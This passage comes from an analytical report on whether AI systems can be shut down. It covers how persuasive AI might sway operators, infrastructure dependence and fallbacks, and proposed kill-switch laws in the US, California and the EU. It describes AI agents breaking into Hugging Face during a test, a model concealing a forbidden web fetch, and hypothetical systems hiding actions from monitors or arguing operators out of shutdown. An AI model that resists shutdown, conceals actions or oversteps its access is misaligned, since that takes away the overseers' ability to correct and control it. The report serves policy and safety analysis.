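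These results support Hinton's premise that AI can be more persuasive than very skilled humans, but they do not show that it could talk an operator out of a shutdown. Participants had little or nothing to lose by moving a slider on a policy they had no strong view about, or by giving away a few pence. An operator has training, a written procedure and colleagues, and would have to answer for ignoring an alarm. If she began at 95 out of 100 in favour of stopping the system, the average shift of 13 points would take her to 82, and she would probably still stop it.

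Averages can hide larger changes, however. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it. AI was also more persuasive than humans even among better-informed participants, by 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 points among less informed ones. A superintelligence might be far more persuasive than any model in these experiments, and could know a lot about the operator it was trying to persuade.

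A fixed procedure helps most if it leaves little to argue about, such as a rule to stop whenever a particular alarm sounds. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for dismissing alerts leaves more room for argument, because a persuasive system could give the operator a convincing explanation of why the alarm was false. The procedure could forbid the operator to consult the system, or allow only short, slow messages, a limit that removed the AI's advantage over debaters in the experiments. But an operator who relied on that system to understand what was happening would then be less able to judge the situation, so she would need a separate source of information.

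The number of operators who must agree to a stop also matters. Suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of talking any one operator out of a stop, and three operators decide independently. If any one of them can order the stop, the system has to persuade all three, and its chance of preventing the stop is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. If all three must agree, it has to persuade only one, and its chance rises to 87.5 percent. Requiring unanimous agreement protects against unnecessary shutdowns, which is attractive when people depend on the system, but it also makes it much easier for the system to prevent a stop by persuasion. In practice the operators' decisions would not be independent, since an argument that works on one may well work on the others.

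Operators may also leave a system running without being persuaded to, as OpenAI's on-call staff did before the Hugging Face intrusion. A system that wanted to avoid shutdown might do better to persuade the people who write the operator's instructions, or the public they answer to, than the operator. Such persuasion could take years of ordinary, helpful conversation. But GPT-4o's users, who missed the model, changed the minds of OpenAI's managers in a few days, and the model did not need to prompt them.

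## Infrastructure that relies on AI

GPT-4o's users missed a model they liked, but few of them depended on it for essential services. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that in the US, AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks.

Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks they still struggle with. They think more is at stake this time, because a failed AI model at a bank may only cause an unnecessary fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility could cut off power or water. They also expect AI to replace human workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in or reverse course. They want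 companies and governments to apply established resilience practices to AI now, while heavy investment in the industry can cover the cost, because later repairs may be too expensive.

A tool can be essential to how a company works and still be easy to replace. Whether people could stop an AI system without serious harm therefore depends on what it does and how quickly something else could do the same job.

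### Advice and control

Infrastructure companies use AI in very different ways. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists real-time management of electrical load, dashboards that help staff analyse data from industrial control systems, and groups of AI agents that support decisions. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* adds demand forecasting, traffic routing and detection of network intrusions "at machine speed".

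An AI model of the power grid is one of the most impressive examples, but it would be among the easiest to give up. Argonne National Laboratory and other US laboratories developed the model, which in demonstrations did computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026). At that rate, a study that takes a utility an hour would take the model about a second. If the model stopped, the utility would lose that speed, but it could go back to waiting an hour without anyone losing power.

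The important comparison is between the time until harm begins and the time a substitute needs to take over.

| What the AI does | If it stops | What could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Studies possible grid failures | Studies take longer | Engineers with older software |
| Forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand | Operators hold more power in reserve | Older forecasting methods, if somebody has maintained them |
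| Routes traffic | Delays build up over minutes or hours | Fixed timings for traffic lights |
| Detects network intrusions | Some attacks spread before staff notice | Simpler automatic rules, which miss more |
| Balances electricity supply and demand in real time | The grid may become unstable within seconds | Conventional automatic controls, since no person is fast enough |

In the last case, a human standing by would be useless. But power grids relied on automatic controls long before modern AI, so the fallback can be a simpler machine. If AI only adjusts the settings of a conventional controller, the controller is still there when the AI stops. The danger comes when a company removes the conventional controller because the AI does the job better.

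Outsiders can't easily tell how many utilities have gone that far. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency", and that the utility Santee Cooper is working with Google on AI-driven forecasting. Forecasts usually only advise operators, but they can come to determine what operators do without anyone changing the software. If operators accept every forecast for five years, they may no longer be able to tell a bad one from a good one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a passive loss of control, in which people stop meaningfully overseeing a system even though it does nothing to prevent oversight.

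### How dependence grows

Companies adopt AI because it saves money or works better. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* predicts that it will reduce costs and improve performance for utilities and their customers, and HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* names competitive pressure as another motive. Companies can adopt AI for these reasons and still keep a way to operate without it, but competition tends to push them to give that up.

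Suppose two rival ports each spend $100 million a year on operations, and AI would save each of them $30 million. Keeping trained staff and the old scheduling system ready as a fallback would cost $10 million a year. A port that keeps the fallback would spend $80 million a year, while its rival would spend $70 million. In every year without a failure, the port with the fallback would look badly run. If its managers drop the fallback, they save $10 million a year, but the old system soon becomes difficult to revive as suppliers stop making parts for it and the people who understood it retire. After ten years, the port may have to rebuild its fallback from nothing, which could take longer than any emergency would allow.

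People can lose skills while they are still doing the job. In the best-known measurement, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

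Because the study compared two periods, something other than AI may explain part of the fall. For instance, the centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may miss more. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or had just got used to waiting for the highlighting. They could probably correct a lapse of attention within days of losing the tool, but regaining a skill would take longer. Even so, a difference appeared among experienced specialists after only three months.

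Italy suddenly lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, when OpenAI blocked it there after an order from the country's data-protection regulator. To measure the effect, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 users, Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The use of tools for getting round internet blocks also rose. However, in their later analysis, of more than 36,000 users, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks.

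ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so programmers had had little time to forget how to work without it. Many users could also bypass the block, and public code is only part of what programmers produce. The case suggests that people can cope well with losing a recent tool they use for part of their work, but it provides little evidence about losing a tool that has replaced the workers who used to do the job.

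Infrastructure operators may lose practice faster than programmers did, because some companies aim to automate routine problems entirely. McKinsey's *Stable, secure, and scalable* recommends that systems resolve common failures automatically, with operators intervening "only when truly novel conditions arise". *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how automation takes over the easy cases that keep operators in practice and leaves them the hard ones. An operator who steps in twice a year, always in a situation nobody has seen before, is poorly prepared to take over from the system.

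Connections between systems add another kind of dependence. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. AI had nothing to do with the fault, but a similar failure could happen if many organisations relied on one AI model. A company that had never bought AI could still suffer because its supplier or bank used it.

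Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI also depends on infrastructure, since data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. This could make restarting after a stop difficult. If a grid needed AI to bring its power stations back and the data centre needed the grid, neither could restart first. Grid operators already prepare for a simpler version of this problem by paying some power stations to be able to start without outside electricity.

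### What a stop might cost

There are few estimates of what stopping AI would cost, and the nearest comparisons concern accidents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, used economic damage as a stand-in for severity when they compared twelve scenarios for losing control of AI. They treated an event as more than a minor deviation only if its economic damage reached the US government's threshold for a national disaster.

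Comparisons like this one measure the damage from a disruption, not from a planned shutdown, in which operators could choose the time, warn customers and keep hospitals supplied. If conventional controls took over, people might not lose any electricity. An unprepared shutdown could do far more damage than an ordinary power cut if it stopped banking, transport and communications at the same time.

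The cost of stopping an AI system also affects how much evidence officials need before they order a stop. Suppose a system might do damage equal to a year of the world's economic output, about $110 trillion, and stopping it would certainly prevent this. If the stop would cost $2.2 trillion, it is worthwhile on average once the chance of the disaster passes about 2 percent. If good fallbacks cut the cost to a tenth of that, a chance of about 0.2 percent is enough. Early warnings of a new kind of danger are usually ambiguous, so being able to act on weaker evidence could matter a great deal.

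### How much independence survives

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a simple model of how much ability to live without AI a population would keep if natural selection determined the outcome. In each generation, a person either maintains an independent capability or relies on AI. Independence reduces the number of offspring by a fraction *c*. The AI fails with probability *p* in each generation, and when it does, only independent people have offspring. People inherit their probability of choosing independence, *f*.

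In a normal generation, people with tendency *f* multiply by 1 − *cf*. In a generation when the AI fails, they multiply by *f*(1 − *c*). Because growth compounds over many generations, selection favours the tendency with the highest average logarithm of growth:

*p* log[*f*(1 − *c*)] + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*), which simplifies to

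*f* = *p*/*c*

with a maximum of 1. The share of people who stay independent equals the chance of failure divided by the cost of independence. If independence costs 30 percent, the results are:

| Chance that AI fails in a generation | Share who stay independent |
|---|---|
| 30% or more | 100% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 3% | 10% |

More reliable AI therefore leaves people less prepared for its failure. Lo and Zhao assume that people can penalise a misbehaving AI system by limiting how far it multiplies, and that their power to do so is proportional to the share of people who remain independent of AI. In their example, the penalties are strong enough only if that share exceeds 40 percent. If independence carries a 30 percent disadvantage, selection keeps that many people independent only when the chance of AI failure is above 12 percent per generation. Selection could thus leave enough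 independent people to survive a failure but too few to control AI.

The speed of AI development complicates this. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and release as an AI generation, and estimate that 25 to 120 cycles fit into a human generation. If each cycle brings a 1 percent chance of failure, 13 cycles are enough to preserve the necessary independence. At 0.2 percent, 64 cycles are needed, so whether people keep enough independence depends on how long the cycles are.

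The model gives a high estimate of the independent share because it assumes that a failure leaves everyone who relied on AI with no descendants. People have less reason to prepare for failures they expect to survive, and Lo and Zhao's general formula for this kind of choice can be used to calculate how much less. With a 10 percent chance of failure and a 30 percent reduction in offspring from staying independent, the independent share is 33 percent if dependent people have no offspring when AI fails, about 18 percent if they have a tenth of their usual number, and zero if they have a fifth.

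Companies don't evolve over human generations, and their managers may care about average results instead of long-run survival. A manager who cares about averages would keep no fallback in any row of the table where the chance of total loss is below 30 percent, because giving up 30 percent every time to avoid a total loss that happens, say, 10 percent of the time lowers the average result. The model's exact shares therefore mean little for policy. The model is more useful for showing that individual incentives may preserve too little independence, and Lo and Zhao suggest that institutions may have to maintain more.

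### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the worry from particular services to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people find them worth repeating. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests.

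People could lose control without any AI system seizing power, as in the drift that Kaczynski described. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because the drafts are better. These effects reinforce one another, since people who have lost economic power also have less influence over the laws that might restore it. People who wanted to switch the AI off might no longer have any say in the decision, even if every off switch still worked.

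States that live on oil revenue offer a useful comparison. Their governments don't need their citizens' taxes, so they can ignore those citizens, and many do. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it remained a democracy. People who lose one form of bargaining power may still keep their influence if they have secured others first. Norway still needs human workers and officials, though, so it only partly shows what would happen if a state needed neither.

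Critics also question whether losing work means losing power. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live on retirement income from what they own, as long as humans and AI systems accept the same law. Pensioners already live this way and are not usually seen as disempowered. However, the workers who uphold pensioners' rights expect to retire themselves, and AI systems would not. Another objection is that AI systems that obey their owners would leave those owners in charge, so the danger would be rule by a small group of people. That is a different problem, but everyone else would still lack power.

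In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that handing decisions to AI could gradually reduce people's influence, but argue that this would amount to permanent disempowerment only if people also lost every realistic way to restore it. Delegation alone doesn't prove such a loss, because people may still have the right to decide, other systems they could switch to, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect these safeguards to weaken, but don't show that all of them must fail. A government can check at least some of them, for instance by testing whether its departments could still work without a particular AI system.

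### What AI still needs from people

Today's AI systems also depend on people to generate electricity, make chips and repair equipment. In 1863, Samuel Butler wrote that machines would probably treat people kindly because their existence depended on ours.

*Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, estimates that disruptions to the supply of grid equipment could reduce the net capacity available in 2030 by roughly 7 to 31 percent, compared with a case without further delays. Companies that plan to generate their own electricity would also be affected, because they need many of the same components.

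Withholding equipment is slow, however, because it can stop a company from building its next data centre but leaves existing ones running. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US authorities could not lawfully cut off electricity fast enough either. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. People do control the supplies, but much of that control takes months or years to have an effect.

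An AI's dependence on people also doesn't guarantee that it will behave well. Lo and Zhao's main model covers families of AI systems that occasionally suffer a shared failure and need people to restore them. Natural selection favours helpful systems only if people restore them in preference to unhelpful ones, and this advantage shrinks as AI gets better at restoring itself. If each cycle brings a 2 percent chance of failure and being helpful uses 10 percent of a system's resources, the advantage vanishes once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. People could preserve it for longer by also rewarding helpful systems in normal times. As long as AI cannot restore itself at all, people have some protection even from unhelpful systems, because in this model the AI population shrinks along with the human one.

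Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that people will eventually lose their leverage. His model treats humans and AI as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before AI. Suppose also that a quarter is enough to maintain the human work and institutions that AI uses. An AI that shared would produce 75 percent of its maximum output with the remaining resources. It would therefore do better to share if it could produce only 50 percent without people, but better to refuse if it could produce 80 percent.

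People could still change the AI's decision by threatening to reduce its output. If refusing to share meant losing 10 percent of its maximum output, the AI would get 70 percent instead of 80, so sharing would again be better for it. If the AI didn't need people at all, the threatened loss would have to exceed 25 percent. Once people can't supply something the AI needs or threaten a large enough loss, their position depends entirely on whether the AI cares about them.

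An off switch is one way to make such a threat, so Mohseni's argument also supports keeping it usable. A threat to stop a system is weak if stopping it would ruin the people making the threat. Fallbacks would therefore give people bargaining power as well as protection during an outage.

Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that leverage declines as AI becomes more capable. He notes that people might keep finding new tasks that AI needs them for. Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. That may be true of an AI with modest aims, but one that wanted ever more land and energy could harm people by taking what they need. It would be unwise to count on AI continuing to need people when many companies are working to automate the tasks it needs them for.

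### Fallbacks, drills and staged withdrawal

Manual fallbacks can work in an emergency. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. Staff drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The control centres were still not fully working two months later, but the companies could supply their customers in the meantime because they had equipment that people could operate manually and staff who knew how to use it.

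A fallback doesn't have to match the AI's performance. A water company could run less efficiently for a month if it kept clean water flowing, and a port could unload food and medicine first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on services that keep people alive, suggests that effective solutions will often come from outside cybersecurity. Paper records, manual valves and stored fuel are cheap compared with a second AI system, and a fault in a shared model would not disable them.

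Drills show whether these measures work. A utility could switch off its AI on a quiet night, ready to restart it if needed, and measure how much of the normal service its staff can provide. If they manage 70 percent, planners know how large the shortfall would be and can decide which customers to serve first. Regular drills also keep staff in practice. Pilots who rely on autopilots can lose practice too, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have them fly by hand more often.

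A drill at one company can mislead, though. If ten utilities all plan to hire the same emergency contractors, each will pass its own test, but the plans will fail if all ten lose their AI on the same day. Regulators would have to test several companies together, including some from different sectors. Such exercises are expensive and slightly dangerous, which may tempt companies to rehearse only on paper.

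Staged withdrawal means removing AI from one function at a time while people watch for problems. It is the least disruptive way to stop when there is no hurry, because staff can repair each fallback before they need the next. It makes most sense to start by removing the AI's power to act and to keep its advice for a while, since advice is often what inexperienced staff need most. But if staff suspect the AI of trying to manipulate them, its advice is dangerous too. A slow withdrawal also gives the AI time to respond if it resists being stopped, so operators need a plan for an immediate stop as well.

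Policy proposals increasingly favour this kind of preparation. RAND (2026) recommends that governments make resilience (the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover) the central aim of AI policy. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, calls for operational resilience to become a central aim of US AI security policy. Its report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Stix and colleagues want operators to check in advance how a failure could spread between connected systems, give AI only the permissions it needs and prepare emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

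The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the US government to designate the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* argues that the sector lacks the asset mapping and information sharing that its role now requires. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) summarises the group's concern that a single attack on AI systems could harm several industries.

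Designating AI as critical infrastructure could make it easier or harder to switch off. Designation could produce a record of who relies on which model, which would have been useful when Anthropic had to cut off every user of Fable 5 because it could not separate them. But governments protect critical infrastructure mainly by keeping it running. An agency that spends years preventing AI outages may be reluctant to order one, unless its duties also include ensuring that the country can manage without AI.

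All these measures are easiest while AI does work that people used to do, because the old methods still exist. A superintelligent system might run services that have never had a human version, such as a grid too complex for any person or conventional program to manage, so there would be no earlier method to return to. Engineers would have to design a simpler mode of operation at the start, and refuse to build anything on the system that could not keep working after a switch to that mode. They would also need to test the simpler mode without relying on the system's assurance that it works.

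## The AI Kill Switch Act and other shutdown laws

No US law requires the developer of a powerful AI model to be able to shut it down, and none ensures that customers could cope if the model were shut down. When the government wanted Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, it fell back on its powers over exports. In July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. The bill would require the largest developers to keep an off switch and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

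### What the bill would require

The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that.

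The revenue test could accidentally exempt the newest models, which developers understand least. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. If "such technology" means a particular model, Anthropic would not have needed an off switch for Fable 5 until 2027. If it means large AI systems in general, sales of Anthropic's older models could have brought the company under the bill from the start. The broader reading fits the sponsors' purpose much better, but the department would have to confirm it in its rules.

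Each company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. The bill sets no limit on how long any of this may take.

Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. This means any of the following, if it happens outside structured testing:

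- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

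Only one of these requires anyone to have suffered harm. The others let officials act early, but they also cover a lot of minor misbehaviour. When Claude Opus 5 fetched a web page by a forbidden method and didn't tell the user, it arguably concealed an action, and it could do the same while a customer was using it. If something similar happened in one task in 100,000, a company whose agents did 100 million tasks a year would have to report about 1,000 incidents, or nearly three a day. Officials could easily miss a serious incident among so many minor ones.

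After determining that a covered incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take any of the steps above, in proportion to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first, but neither could veto the order. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress.

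A company that broke the rules would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order. The larger fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that barely meets the $500 million test. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, it is about 15 percent of daily revenue, so paying might cost less than withdrawing a popular model. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

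### The bill's prospects in December 2026

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The legislative tracker PolicyRisk lists no votes on the bill and at least 11 cosponsors by early October, two of them Republicans. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, wants the House to pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January. If Congress doesn't enact it by then, he will have to introduce it again.

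Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed a kill switch among several leading proposals but found no consensus among Democrats on which would reach a final law. President Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry. In their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

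### Whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face intrusion

The bill's wording makes it doubtful that it addresses the problems behind either the Hugging Face intrusion or the Fable 5 dispute. Its sponsors say it addresses both in a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test called ExploitGym. The bill excludes whatever happens inside "red-teaming or other structured testing", but it is unclear whether that covers the break-in. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill counts it only in a controlled environment. Homeland Security could therefore argue that the test stopped qualifying once the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could answer that the agents attacked Hugging Face in order to pass the test, so it was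 still "other structured testing", a term the bill doesn't define.

The testing exclusion is probably a bigger obstacle than the bill's reference to systems offered to third parties. The bill mentions third parties only when it defines a covered company, and it defines a covered system by the cost of its computing power alone. One could reasonably conclude that OpenAI, having qualified through its commercial models, would owe the same duties for an equally large research model. If the bill instead reaches only models offered to customers, an order could have stopped the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol but not the roughly 19 in 20 that ran on an unreleased research model.

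Even a bill that clearly covered the intrusion would not have stopped it. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so its report would have been due by 4 August, three weeks after Hugging Face had cut them off. If OpenAI had treated the alert of 27 June as a covered incident, the deadline would have been 12 July, by which time the agents were already inside Hugging Face. In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion.

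The audit might have been more useful, because government inspectors checking compliance with an order would have had a reason to look for the version of the research model that OpenAI missed when it shut down the rest.

The bill's terms don't fit the Fable 5 case any better. An emergency order requires a covered incident to have occurred, but Amazon's researchers had only shown that someone could bypass the model's safeguards. They did so in what was probably a structured test, and the model wasn't pursuing a goal of its own.

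The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would avoid some of these gaps. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could therefore suspend work on an unreleased research model without waiting for an incident. However, officials who saw only agents swapping messages on 27 June would have struggled to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Lieu's bill has a lower threshold once an event qualifies as an incident. Congress could combine the two bills' approaches by covering internal models and ending the testing exclusion as soon as a model reaches a computer outside the test.

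### If hospitals relied on the model

Suppose 500 hospitals use one company's model to set drug doses and assign beds, and the model begins hiding some of its actions from the company's monitor. This would be a covered incident because the model is on sale and in ordinary use. The Secretary could order a shutdown the same day, and the company would have to notify the hospitals if possible.

The bill would not guarantee the hospitals a fallback. When writing its rules, Homeland Security would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, but it could decide to require neither. The hospitals would have no duty to keep paper charts or trained staff ready.

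An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not expressly require the Secretary to weigh the harm of stopping the model. A sensible Secretary would do that anyway, perhaps by cutting off other customers first and giving hospitals a day to change over. That would work only if the company knew which accounts belonged to hospitals. Switching to an earlier version of the model would help if the fault was new, but the earlier version might have it too. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the same concern about continuity for businesses.

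Companies also would not have to test the switch. The bill requires them to "maintain a technical capability", and an audit is mandatory only after an order. Homeland Security could investigate earlier and would have to publish standards for shutting systems down, but those standards would be voluntary. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, which shows why testing matters.

Regular tests could make a large difference. Suppose changes to a company's software break the switch at random, once every two years on average. If nobody tests it, the chance that it still works after five years is *e*^−2.5, or about 8 percent. If staff test it every three months and repair any fault they find, it will work about 94 percent of the time. The two-year figure is invented, but large online services change their software constantly, and people won't notice that an unused switch has broken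 until they try it.

### California's veto and change of course

California came close to requiring an off switch in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the CBS News article *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. This requirement would have applied before training began, so it would have suited an unreleased research model better than Lieu's bill does. It covered only copies under the developer's control, and developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The state could have sued a developer that broke the law, but the bill gave no official a special power to order a shutdown.

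*California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all criticised SB 1047, partly for "technically infeasible requirements". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

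On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to study a kill switch after all. He did not require a switch but asked for a report on its feasibility by 16 November, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado* (2026) adds that he also asked whether an independent organisation should continually verify that the switch works. Nothing in the federal bill goes that far.

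The report recommended that developers show they can shut down their models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, instead of the current 15 days. If OpenAI had been required to report the 27 June alert within 48 hours, the state would have known about it by 29 June, 12 days before the agents took anything from Hugging Face.

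State officials could also order a shutdown themselves. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

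None of this is law yet. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and asked legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Congress could block it, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from placing new duties on developers in several areas. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective.

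### Stop powers in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in requiring a stop function for some AI systems. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that control critical infrastructure or help decide whom to hire. Their makers must include a stop button or a similar procedure that lets the people overseeing a system bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The EU has postponed these duties until at least December 2027.

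The phrase "in a safe state" comes closer than anything in Lieu's bill to protecting people who rely on a system. Under that wording, a machine that doses patients could not just freeze halfway through an infusion. Another article mentions backup plans as one way to make high-risk systems robust, but does not require them. Article 14 also applies to only one product at a time. A nurse could safely stop the dosing machine, but she would have no authority over the underlying model, which could keep running for everyone else.

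The European Commission has that authority under Article 93. It can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the American bill's largest fine. The supervisory process may begin with discussions between the Commission and the company, so it seems better suited to a dispute lasting months than to an emergency. Article 93 also doesn't require the company to stop the model outside Europe.

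Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The title comes from the argument that superintelligences created in the United States would overwhelm people anyway. The leading developers are not British, so a British order could do little to stop them from building such a system.

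A British switch could still protect people in Britain from some dangers. The government could cut hospitals and banks off from a foreign model that had started to misbehave, or halt copies running in British data centres. This would help if the problem was an unreliable model or a limited intrusion, but it would help much less against a superintelligence that could act freely from abroad.

| Law or proposal | What it requires | Who can order a stop | Status in December 2026 |
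|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to restrict or shut down large commercial systems | Homeland Security, after an incident | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety assessments, audits and incident reports | Commerce Department, if catastrophe is imminent | In committee |
| California's SB 1047 | Ability to shut down a large model promptly, from before training | No official had a special power | Vetoed in 2024 |
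| California's 2026 recommendations | Demonstrated ability to shut down | The state, if the developer cannot or will not contain an imminent danger | Not yet law |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A stop function for high-risk systems | The person overseeing the system | Law, but postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Compliance with a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | European Commission | Law |

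### Objections to mandatory switches

A mistaken order could do a lot of damage before anyone corrected it. Under Lieu's bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Hospitals that relied on the model might wait a week for a decision, and if the Secretary didn't answer, the request would be denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. Supporters note that the bill allows a graduated response, so officials could slow a model down or disable one capability before shutting it off. This would limit the damage only if officials used the milder measures when in doubt.

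A deeper problem is that the bill ties the emergency power to whether an incident has happened rather than to how serious the danger is. A trivial act of concealment would trigger it, but private test results suggesting a 5 percent chance of catastrophe would not, even though a shutdown might then do much more good than harm. California's standard is better in this respect.

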